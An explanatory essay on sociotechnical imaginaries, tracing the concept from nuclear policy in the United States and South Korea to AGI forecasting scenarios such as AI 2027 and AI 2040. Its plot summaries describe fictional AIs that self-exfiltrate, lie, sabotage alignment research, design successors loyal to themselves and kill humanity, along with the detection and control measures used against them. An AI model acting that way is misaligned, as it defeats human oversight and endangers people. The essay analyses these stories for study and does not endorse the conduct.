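# Sociotechnical imaginaries in AGI forecasting scenarios

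## What is a sociotechnical imaginary, and what is an AGI scenario?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable society that people expect science and technology to bring about. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how research and inventions shape societies and vice versa. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 in *Containing the Atom*, an article on nuclear power. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the founding texts. They then read 306 journal articles that made substantive use of the concept, on subjects including hydraulic fracturing, egg donation and smart cities.

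An AGI scenario is a detailed, dated story of how the world could go as people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Leading examples are *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026. Scenario writers set out to describe what the machines will be able to do and when, but they also have to decide who owns the machines, which governments matter and what counts as a good outcome. The concept of an imaginary helps examine those decisions.

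### Origins of the term

Most people know "imaginary" as an adjective and are puzzled to see it used as a noun. Nerlich and Morris (2015), in *Imagining imaginaries*, trace the usage to Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek émigré in France who held that a society exists only because its members collectively imagine it in certain ways. Benedict Anderson similarly argued that most citizens of a nation will never meet, yet print lets them picture themselves as one community. For the philosopher Charles Taylor, a social imaginary is the common understanding that lets people carry on shared practices and accept them as legitimate. *Imagined Social Collectives*, a reading list from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, includes both Anderson and Taylor. Imbong (2023) recounts in *Neocolonialism and the Technopolitics of Specialization* that Jasanoff admired this tradition but thought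 it had neglected science and technology, two of the strongest forces in modern life.

In 2009, Jasanoff and Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries at the national level, as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" found in "the design and fulfillment of nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". On this view, a reactor programme embodies ideas about what the state owes its citizens as well as ideas about physics. The funding proposal that preceded the article, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, had already stressed that such visions both describe futures that people could attain and prescribe the ones they ought to attain.

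### One technology, two countries

The 2009 article compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries took part in the American "Atoms for Peace" campaign. President Eisenhower gave his speech of that name to the United Nations in December 1953, and South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two states went on to attach very different meanings to the technology.

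In the United States the central idea was containment. The state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control. Jasanoff and Kim cite Supreme Court rulings that left the judgment of nuclear danger largely to Congress and its expert regulator. In 1978 the court upheld a legal cap, then $560 million, on the industry's liability for an accident. In 1983 it ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to consider the psychological distress of nearby residents before letting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restart. The other reactor at the Pennsylvania plant had partly melted down in 1979. Containment also extends to the far future. The Department of Energy has had to plan "permanent markers" at a repository for military nuclear waste in New Mexico to stop later generations from digging into the site by accident.

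South Korea's dominant vision was "atoms for development". Its leaders treated the reactor as a means of building a modern, self-reliant economy. The new authoritarian constitution that President Park Chung Hee issued in 1972 included an article on promoting science and technology to develop the national economy. Nuclear accidents were a much smaller part of this vision. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for them at 3 billion won, or $6.2 million, about a ninetieth of the American figure at the time. The cap had risen to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below an American total of $10 billion. Later, when the government needed a site for its nuclear waste, it offered the host region a development package of a $300 million subsidy, an annual fee and the headquarters of the state nuclear company.

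Jasanoff and Kim use the contrast to explain why the two countries responded so differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement. An obvious rival explanation is repression, since Park's government was authoritarian and fear of arrest may have kept people from protesting. In response, Jasanoff and Kim cite historians who found spontaneous popular consent under Park. They also point to the 1990s, after South Korea had become a democracy, when an international consortium agreed to supply reactors to North Korea. Many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with those who did, accepted the plan because it promised to ease tension and hardship in the North. This is decent evidence that the national vision influenced even its opponents, though it did not influence everyone. Residents of Buan, a rural area where the government tried to site a waste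 repository between 2003 and 2005, had other ideas of a good life, and according to *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* those ideas stayed marginal in nuclear policy.

The same vision appeared outside nuclear power. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk became notorious for fabricating results in stem cell research. In a poll taken afterward, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to clone embryos. Foreign observers called this nationalism, while Jasanoff and her colleagues read it as the pursuit of a national future in which homegrown science secures prosperity. They noted that stem cells had also stirred arguments about national identity in Germany and the United States.

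This comparison does not show how much the imaginaries caused. South Korea and the United States also differed in wealth, political system and dependence on imported technology, and comparing two countries cannot separate those factors. *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes the purpose of comparison as exposing assumptions that each society takes for granted, without necessarily establishing causes that hold elsewhere. Imbong also objects that scholars who use the concept tend to assume that every country is free to imagine its own future, whereas poorer countries often depend on technology and expertise that richer ones control.

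### The 2015 definition, part by part

In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures ...". The new definition no longer mentions nations, so companies, social movements and professional societies can also have imaginaries. This matters for AGI because private companies build most of the leading systems. Harvard's programme gives IBM, Apple, Greenpeace and the Gates Foundation as examples in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*.

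"Collectively held" means that one person's vision, however persuasive, becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. The book's chapter on Cecil Rhodes traces how his plans for mining, farming and racial separation in southern Africa became the infrastructure of a racist state. The sociologist Mark Carrigan questions this requirement in *The voyages of concepts* (2021). Jasanoff writes that a vision must be "communally adopted", but Carrigan suspects that the phrase explains nothing, because we may call a vision communal simply because it has spread. He also doubts that a group ever holds a single vision, given how many factions a political party contains.

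"Institutionally stabilized" means that laws, budgets and organisations sustain the vision after its founders' enthusiasm fades. Park's constitutional article did this in South Korea.

"Publicly performed" means that people act out the vision where others can see. Matthew Paskins, reviewing the book for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS), describes how schoolchildren in Rwanda marked the opening of a computer centre with a comic sketch they had written about how computers would transform their lives. Leaders also perform visions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of AGI and corporate authority, takes the chief executive's essay as its model case. A prediction carries a different weight when it comes from the head of the company building the system than when it comes from an anonymous blogger.

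A story about AGI that ends in disaster, as some of the best-known do, can still belong to an imaginary, even though the definition refers to "desirable futures." Jasanoff chose the word "desirable" because she thinks that efforts to build new technology rest on hopes of social progress, and that fears accompany those hopes. She and Kim had also written in 2009 that imaginaries include warnings about the hazards of pushing innovation too hard or too fast. A writer who describes a disaster has to show what it destroys, and so reveals what they think is worth keeping.

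According to the last part of the definition, science and technology make the desired society possible, and that society in turn supports more science and technology. In South Korea, reactors were meant to bring growth, and a state committed to growth would pay for them. Paskins observes that the underlying belief that technical advance can deliver a shared way of life is itself an imaginary with a history, and that many people do not hold it.

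Carrigan's sharpest point is that each condition in the definition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, independently of the others, so two things that both qualify as sociotechnical imaginaries may have little in common. This matters for AGI scenarios because a story can be famous without any law or budget behind it. STS scholars have a separate term, vanguard vision, for a future that a small leading group promotes before the wider society has adopted it.

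### Co-production and the sociology of expectations

The concept grew out of an older idea of Jasanoff's, co-production. In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) defined it as the proposition that the ways we know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge depends on institutions, money and conventions, and societies organise themselves around what they take to be known, so neither simply determines the other. In an interview with Future Earth, *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Jasanoff gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a new kind of body that tries to bring a new kind of problem into the world. She said that people who build such a body to describe the world are also building a picture of the world as they want it to be. A chart of AI progress can work similarly. Somebody has to decide which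 human tasks count as a measure of intelligence, and that choice reflects the work a society values. Companies and ministries then plan by the chart.

The sociology of expectations, a neighbouring field, studies how promises about the future affect the present. Jasanoff and Kim cite one of its main overviews, which Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente published in 2006. A confident promise draws investors, whose money pays for laboratories. The laboratories attract graduates, and officials who notice the money and talent write the technology into their plans, all of which makes the promise easier to keep. Promises can also collapse, and their backers then lose their money. Moore's law is the standard example of a promise that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year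 and predicted that the growth would continue. He later revised the rate to every two years. Chipmakers helped to sustain the trend by building their schedules around it, each expecting its rivals to keep up. Moore's prediction was an expectation but not an imaginary, because it contained no picture of a good society.

### What an imaginary is not

Harvard's introductory page for *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas and problem frames. A policy agenda is the list of matters that officials are attending to, such as finding a site for nuclear waste. A problem frame is a way of defining an issue that makes some answers look sensible and others irrelevant. If waste disposal is defined as an engineering problem, for instance, residents' objections become an obstacle. An imaginary is less explicit than either, less tied to one issue or goal, and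 harder to hold anyone politically accountable for.

A master narrative is a grand story that uses the past to justify the present, such as the story that science always brings progress. Imaginaries draw less on historical memory and look further ahead. In this research programme, imaginaries also differ from "media packages", the stock phrases and images journalists use to present a topic. Imaginaries involve more than words and often accompany the use of state power, including the management of dissent. Jasanoff and Kim's examples include public funding and investment in infrastructure.

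By this standard, a scenario on a website is a text rather than an imaginary, however many people read it. For it to become an imaginary, somebody would still have to act on it by legislating, spending or building. A scenario can, however, express an imaginary that its writers already share with others, or propose one that others may later adopt.

### AGI, forecasts and scenarios

Writers disagree about what counts as AGI. Some define it as AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, others as AI that matches them at most economically valuable work. The choice affects the scenario, because the second definition measures intelligence by what employers pay for. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

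An intelligence explosion is one proposed route from the first stage to the second. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, better systems do better research, and progress could become very fast. That depends on whether each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) credits the idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician, in 1966, and follows it to Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005, who presented machines' overtaking of human intelligence as inevitable. Good had described it as a possibility. The change matters because, according to *The Compulsory Imaginary*, one of the main effects of imaginaries is to make one course of events look natural when people could have chosen others.

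A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, such as "a 30 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030". Once the dates in a large set of forecasts have passed, anyone can check whether the events given a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time.

A writer can think every step in a scenario is likely and still think the whole scenario is improbable. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The scenario may still be the most likely single story at that level of detail, because added detail makes rival stories less probable too. Some writers offer a scenario as their best guess, and others as a warning or a plan, so readers need to know its purpose before judging it.

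Detail also makes a scenario useful to someone looking for an imaginary. A bare forecast about AGI needs only a capability and a date, but a story needs characters, and some of them have to make decisions. The questions that Jasanoff and her colleagues meant to ask about national technology policies in 2007 apply almost unchanged: who belongs, which futures people desire, who is ahead, and who wins and loses. A writer will have thought hard about some of the answers and settled others without noticing while working out the plot. If a president and a chief executive settle the pace of AI development over a weekend, the writer may have meant only to describe a believable weekend, but in that world no legislature votes and no union or court objects in time to matter. Reading a scenario this way means asking what kind of society the story takes for granted and who runs it, which can't be learned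 from its dates and probabilities.

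## What do the best-known AGI scenarios describe?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the two best-known AGI scenarios fifteen months apart, and they share most of their writers. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and the race ends either in human extinction or with a small committee in control of the superintelligence. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes how the two governments could agree to stop racing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance, read *AI 2027*.

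### Who wrote the first scenario, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety, and Romeo Dean was finishing his computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

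The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a developing crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and on the technology. The first ending they finished depicts a disaster. They then wrote a second from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

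AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that its story is not a recommendation. It calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile because working out a concrete story raises questions that vague claims hide, and because readers can check concrete claims later. It also offers prizes for the best rival scenarios.

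AI 2027 presents its later chapters as less certain than its earlier ones. The chapters up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI does much of the AI research, and the scenario says progress could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than it describes, so events that fill one year of the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

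Kokotajlo had published an earlier, shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He and his co-authors credit it with foreseeing models that reason step by step in text, the use of more computing power for each answer, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. They admit that it also got many things wrong. The successes are impressive, although they chose which ones to list. The successes are also weaker evidence about the later scenario, because its most important events depend on how superhuman AI would behave.

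### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever American AI firm is ahead. Its American rivals trail it by three to nine months. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world and focusing on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would otherwise.

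China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind and short of chips, because China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had been suspicious of software companies, orders a national effort under DeepCent and a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Late in the year OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1. Junior programmers struggle to find work, the stock market finishes 2026 up 30 percent, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

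In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027. The safety team finds that the model might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, so OpenBrain keeps it in-house. A month later, Chinese spies steal it by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The US President authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, but they do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

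Agent-3 follows in March and automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because the parts of research other than coding become bottlenecks. Agent-3 also does much of its reasoning in streams of numbers instead of English, so people can no longer follow it by reading. Early in its training it sometimes invents data. Further training makes this rarer, but the researchers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

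The public learns about AI progress slowly. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3. Sixty percent of Americans disapprove of the company and 25 percent approve. By August the White House regards AI as a matter of national survival. Officials consider seizing other companies' data centres for OpenBrain and ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese ones. China, which is behind in the AI race, wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

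In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Its developer, the fictional company OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 comes to treat OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

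The safety researchers have two reasons to suspect Agent-4. Adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated work. Neither finding is conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The researchers write a memo about their concerns, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October.

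In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee in which company executives and government officials jointly manage OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, but OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra safety training while continuing at almost full speed.

### The 6–4 vote and the two endings

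In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the American government's trust through charm and advice. By the end of 2028, special economic zones under AI direction are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace agreement that would replace them both with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. People celebrate the deal, but it serves only the AIs. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and its robots then colonise space.

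In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, but the researchers can see how it is misaligned and use what they learn to train better successors.

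To keep ahead of China, the President folds the other American AGI projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A superintelligence named Safer-4 arrives in April 2028. It bargains with DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned and willing to betray China in exchange for resources in space. A treaty averts war, and most people grow rich without needing to work. In 2030 protests and a bloodless coup bring elections to China, and countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls. Everyone is still subject to the decisions of the few people in charge of the AIs.

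The two votes differ by two people, and humanity survives if those two choose to slow down. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the course that seemed most plausible, and the slowdown as the most likely way for people to stay in control instead. It favors the vote to slow down but does not endorse many of the choices that follow it.

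### How the dates moved

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that its authors expected AGI that year. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much earlier than the next few years but could arrive decades later.

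According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the second scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the group finished the 2027 story, while his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The earliest estimate on the team therefore shaped the story, though most of its writers thought events would probably take longer.

In July 2025 the authors reported that changes to their forecast had moved its median a year and a half later. In December they replaced a chart of AI's coding progress because they had drawn the original curve incorrectly. They also noted that Lifland's median at publication had been 2030 for a superhuman coder, an AI that does everything the best human programmer can do but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's estimate has since stayed close to the original story. In the July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he gave the end of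 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. These medians are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series.

### A plan for stopping the race

The second scenario moves the full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2030, assuming nothing is done to stop it. According to Hamamoto, the dates come from different people, so the gap is not one person's three-year revision. Kokotajlo gave such rapid progress about a 50% chance by 2027 when the group began writing, and 2030 was Larsen's equivalent year when work started on the new story.

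Larsen led the second project and had the final say on its content. Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo returned, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them. Alexander wrote less this time. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he stayed off the author list partly so he could discuss the plan more freely.

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The treaty is the recommendation, and the predictions concern what would happen after governments adopted it. Alexander says the writers simply decided that America would make wise choices, but required every other country to behave believably and cheat when cheating would benefit it. China therefore needed a convincing reason to agree, and he says the team spent more time on that reason than on almost any other part of the story.

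*Plan A* is written as a story to allow what its team calls "scenario scrutiny", the idea that describing, year by year, a world in which a policy works will expose gaps and unpleasant side effects that a list of principles can hide. In a follow-up post also titled *Plan A* (2026), Larsen asked for rival scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive, and complained that other proposals, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, are more abstract. The team tested the plan in tabletop exercises and discussed it with policymakers, national security experts and staff at frontier AI companies.

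The new scenario begins the same way as the old one. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By the 2028 election AI is the biggest issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the President calls for an end to the race and proposes a joint agreement. China has the same fears about unemployment, social disorder and rogue machines, and because it is behind, it also benefits from an agreement that keeps the two countries level.

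Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement depends on counting chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are made in only a few factories and kept in data centres too large to hide. Chip owners and suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, while existing models keep running on hardware fitted with devices that would reveal hidden training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is concealing no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Most other countries then join the agreement.

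AI research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish almost all of their AI research, while customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth principle is reversibility. New data centres keep adding computing power, so if the treaty collapsed after several years, a new race would run much faster than the old one. To prevent this, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the agreement fails, both countries lose those chips and the race restarts from roughly where it stopped. The scenario's name for this arrangement is "mutually assured compute destruction".

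Even in the slowdown, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and the government shares the proceeds through a "citizen's dividend" as AI and robots take over most paid work. Accounts differ on the size of the dividend. In Alexander's launch essay, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, who checked the text again in October, gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The authors say they are unsure of the numbers, so the exact sums are best read as rough.

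In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments pause its development and set the existing systems to work on alignment. By 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them powers that cannot be taken back, and development toward superintelligence resumes. Alexander thinks the year in the title is there mainly for the flow of the story, and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100, people should let them.

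### The authors' own odds

The authors do not expect any of this to happen. Hamamoto reports their estimates from a supplement that compares several possible American strategies. Five of the authors estimated the odds that America would follow each strategy, and Lifland estimated how well each would turn out if the country attempted it from early 2029.

| Plan | What happens | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
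|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses its lead to improve safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | The United States regulates its own companies to buy time | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

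A sixth option, Plan S, would halt the development of more capable AI for at least a few years. The comparison gives no separate odds for it. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Rodriguez and Cox report somewhat higher odds, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A "or something like it", a broader event. Kokotajlo told them that even under Plan A he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

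The scenario's predictions are hard to check because its claims about growth in 2032 or the state of alignment research in 2038 apply only if governments adopt the plan, which is unlikely by the scenario's own estimate. Low odds do not count against the plan as a recommendation, since the purpose of publishing a recommendation is to make its adoption more likely.

### What changed and what stayed the same

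Washington's behavior changes the most. In *AI 2027* the President mostly defers to advisers from the technology industry and lets OpenBrain race on, while in the new story the President stops the race. China's behavior changes less. In *AI 2027* it steals Agent-2 but keeps asking for a treaty, and in the race ending it offers major concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees. The two stories therefore share the assumption that China would accept a deal, but differ on whether America would offer one.

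In *AI 2027*, a single firm working in secret drives the story. Companies lose that central role in *AI 2040*, where dozens of firms publish their methods and governments set the limits. The idea of a good outcome has also changed, or at least is now stated more strictly. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, presented its slowdown ending as the more hopeful one. *AI 2040* describes that earlier forecast as a choice between extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power", and it refers readers to the same slowdown ending to see where Plan C leads.

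Much of the old story remains. The same two governments make the main decisions, and others join once those two have agreed on the main terms. AI automates its own improvement unless someone intervenes, people lose most of their jobs and live on state payments, and superintelligence still arrives. Axios' *First look* (2026), which broke the news of the plan, summarized the group's position as a belief that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In the group's scenario somebody solves alignment, but the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody does.

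## How do researchers read a scenario for its values?

To find a scenario's ideas about matters such as who should run the world, researchers who study imaginaries often use discourse analysis, a systematic reading of texts for what their writers include, omit and take for granted. Once 2027 is over, anyone will be able to compare the dates in *AI 2027* with what happened, but that won't show whether its ideas of this kind are sound.

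Researchers start by choosing texts that are worth comparing. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett, compares essays by two AI chief executives that belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other. If he had compared an essay with a shareholder letter, many of the differences would have come from the genre. Researchers then apply a fixed list of questions to every text, because without one it is easy to collect only the passages that support a conclusion they already hold.

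The researcher then codes the text, attaching a short label, such as "inevitability" or "faith in markets", to each passage that bears on a question, and keeps the wording that justified the label so that other people can dispute it. Finally, the researcher compares the labels across texts, which also reveals omissions. In a guide to studying imaginaries, the STEPS Centre at the University of Sussex advises paying attention to the "not-theres" as well as to what is present. Every text leaves out almost everything, so researchers need a comparison to see which omissions are interesting. For example, the absence of trade unions from one scenario becomes interesting when another scenario covering the same years gives them a role.

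### Three manifestos, four questions

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev applied this procedure to the debate about AI risk in *The Stories We Govern By*. They divided the debate into three camps and read one manifesto from each. The first camp fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and its manifesto comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they describe as the camp's largest and most established organisation. The second camp, the accelerationists, wants AI built as fast as possible. It has few formal organisations, so they chose a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third camp consists of critical AI scholars, who concentrate on harms that AI already does, such as surveillance and racial bias. Its manifesto comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

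| Question | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the future society look like, and is AI a solution or a threat? | Extinction, unless governments create an international "off switch" | Abundance, as intelligence and energy increase together | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
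| Who shapes technology, who wins and loses, and which values count? | Whoever controls superintelligence gains power briefly, then everyone loses; survival matters most | Entrepreneurs and engineers lead and regulators get in the way; ambition and efficiency matter most | Communities take part in the research and share the credit; care and reciprocity matter most |
| How does AI fit into the history of science? | AI takes over research from people | AI multiplies human intelligence, and technology can solve any material problem | Science is political, and its worth depends on who uses it and how |
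| Is AI's course fixed, or can people change it? | Disaster is almost certain without drastic global action | Prosperity comes through free markets and by no other route | Inequality persists unless communities organise against it |

On the first three questions, Oldenburg and Papyshev support their labels with quotations that readers can check. They illustrate Andreessen's view of growth with his line "We believe everything good is downstream of growth." They also note that he dismisses critics as Luddites or communists, which makes optimism a moral duty. They infer MIRI's values partly from its complaint that AI labs and researchers are not taking the problem seriously. DAIR's writers call taking part in research a form of labour and want participants paid for it, which reveals more about their idea of a good society than a general statement about justice would.

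The study's main criticism comes from the fourth question. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each describes a future that is bound to arrive unless people adopt its remedy, whether global governance, unregulated innovation or grassroots organising. They include DAIR even though its writers reject the idea that technology follows a set course. In their view, DAIR has replaced technological determinism with a social kind, in which existing inequalities determine what AI will do. They think such stories crowd out modest, adjustable policies.

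The researchers deserve credit for holding critics of the AI industry to the same standard as its supporters, but their charge of fatalism is the weakest part of the study. This part of the analysis quotes no full sentence from any of the three manifestos, and it treats conditional warnings as prophecies. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will spread is not a fatalist, and people who thought AI's course was fixed would have little reason to publish a manifesto about changing it. It is still fair to object that a writer who offers one disaster and one remedy hides everything in between. MIRI's choice between drastic global action and extinction fits that description. DAIR's document fits it less well, since it mostly sets out how to conduct research fairly.

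Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in government policy. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk classes in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to decide which models needed oversight. They see similar thinking in Brazil, Russia and China, but view Britain's AI Security Institute more favorably because it seems to learn from how people use AI. Since the determinism label fits almost every document, it doesn't help much in telling them apart.

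Oldenburg and Papyshev's alternative is "pragmatic" governance, in which officials record the harms AI causes, try out rules in small pilots and revise them. One objection is that people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that pragmatists can still debate and test catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses, and they point to American nuclear regulators, who updated their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may not hold for AI, and they do not resolve the question. Their analysis sorts the camps by their values but does not determine which camp is right about the danger.

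### Whose view is it?

Nobody appears to have published a reading of *AI 2027* that uses the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, but some related readings compare it with fiction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai 2027 as sci fi*, treats both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios as science fiction to find their "load-bearing assumptions". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 compares *AI 2027* with fan fiction, whose readers already know and care about the fictional world. The reading below therefore appears to be new, and no other researcher has checked it.

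Oldenburg and Papyshev's fourth question, whether AI's course is fixed, is a good one to try on a scenario. In the October 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies "insist" that an arms race is under way, that AGI is inevitable and that America has to be first. A researcher who searched the text for "inevitable" would find this sentence and might code the whole scenario as determinist.

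Coding the sentence as the scenario's own view that AGI is inevitable would be a mistake, because it reports what some of the characters claim. "Insist" implies that they are meeting resistance, and in the next sentence Congress does not believe them and sends out subpoenas. OpenBrain had already announced AGI in July, so by October its allies are less making a prediction than giving Congress a reason not to intervene. The right code is something like "inevitability, claimed by interested parties, disputed by legislators".

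The September chapter is harder to interpret. OpenBrain's leaders are weighing the safety team's request to stop using Agent-4, with their Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. The chapter then includes an unattributed claim that a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future."

This may be the leaders' own reasoning. Novelists often give a character's thoughts without writing "she thought", a technique called free indirect style, and the sentence just before this one describes what the leaders were weighing. It may also be the narrator telling readers how things stand. The neighbouring chapters don't settle the question, but they do mark whose view they are giving, which the September chapter doesn't do here. In August, the White House believes it must continue developing AI or lose catastrophically to China, and the text adds "in their eyes".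 In October, the case against slowing down is attributed to "less concerned researchers and executives" and called a counterargument.

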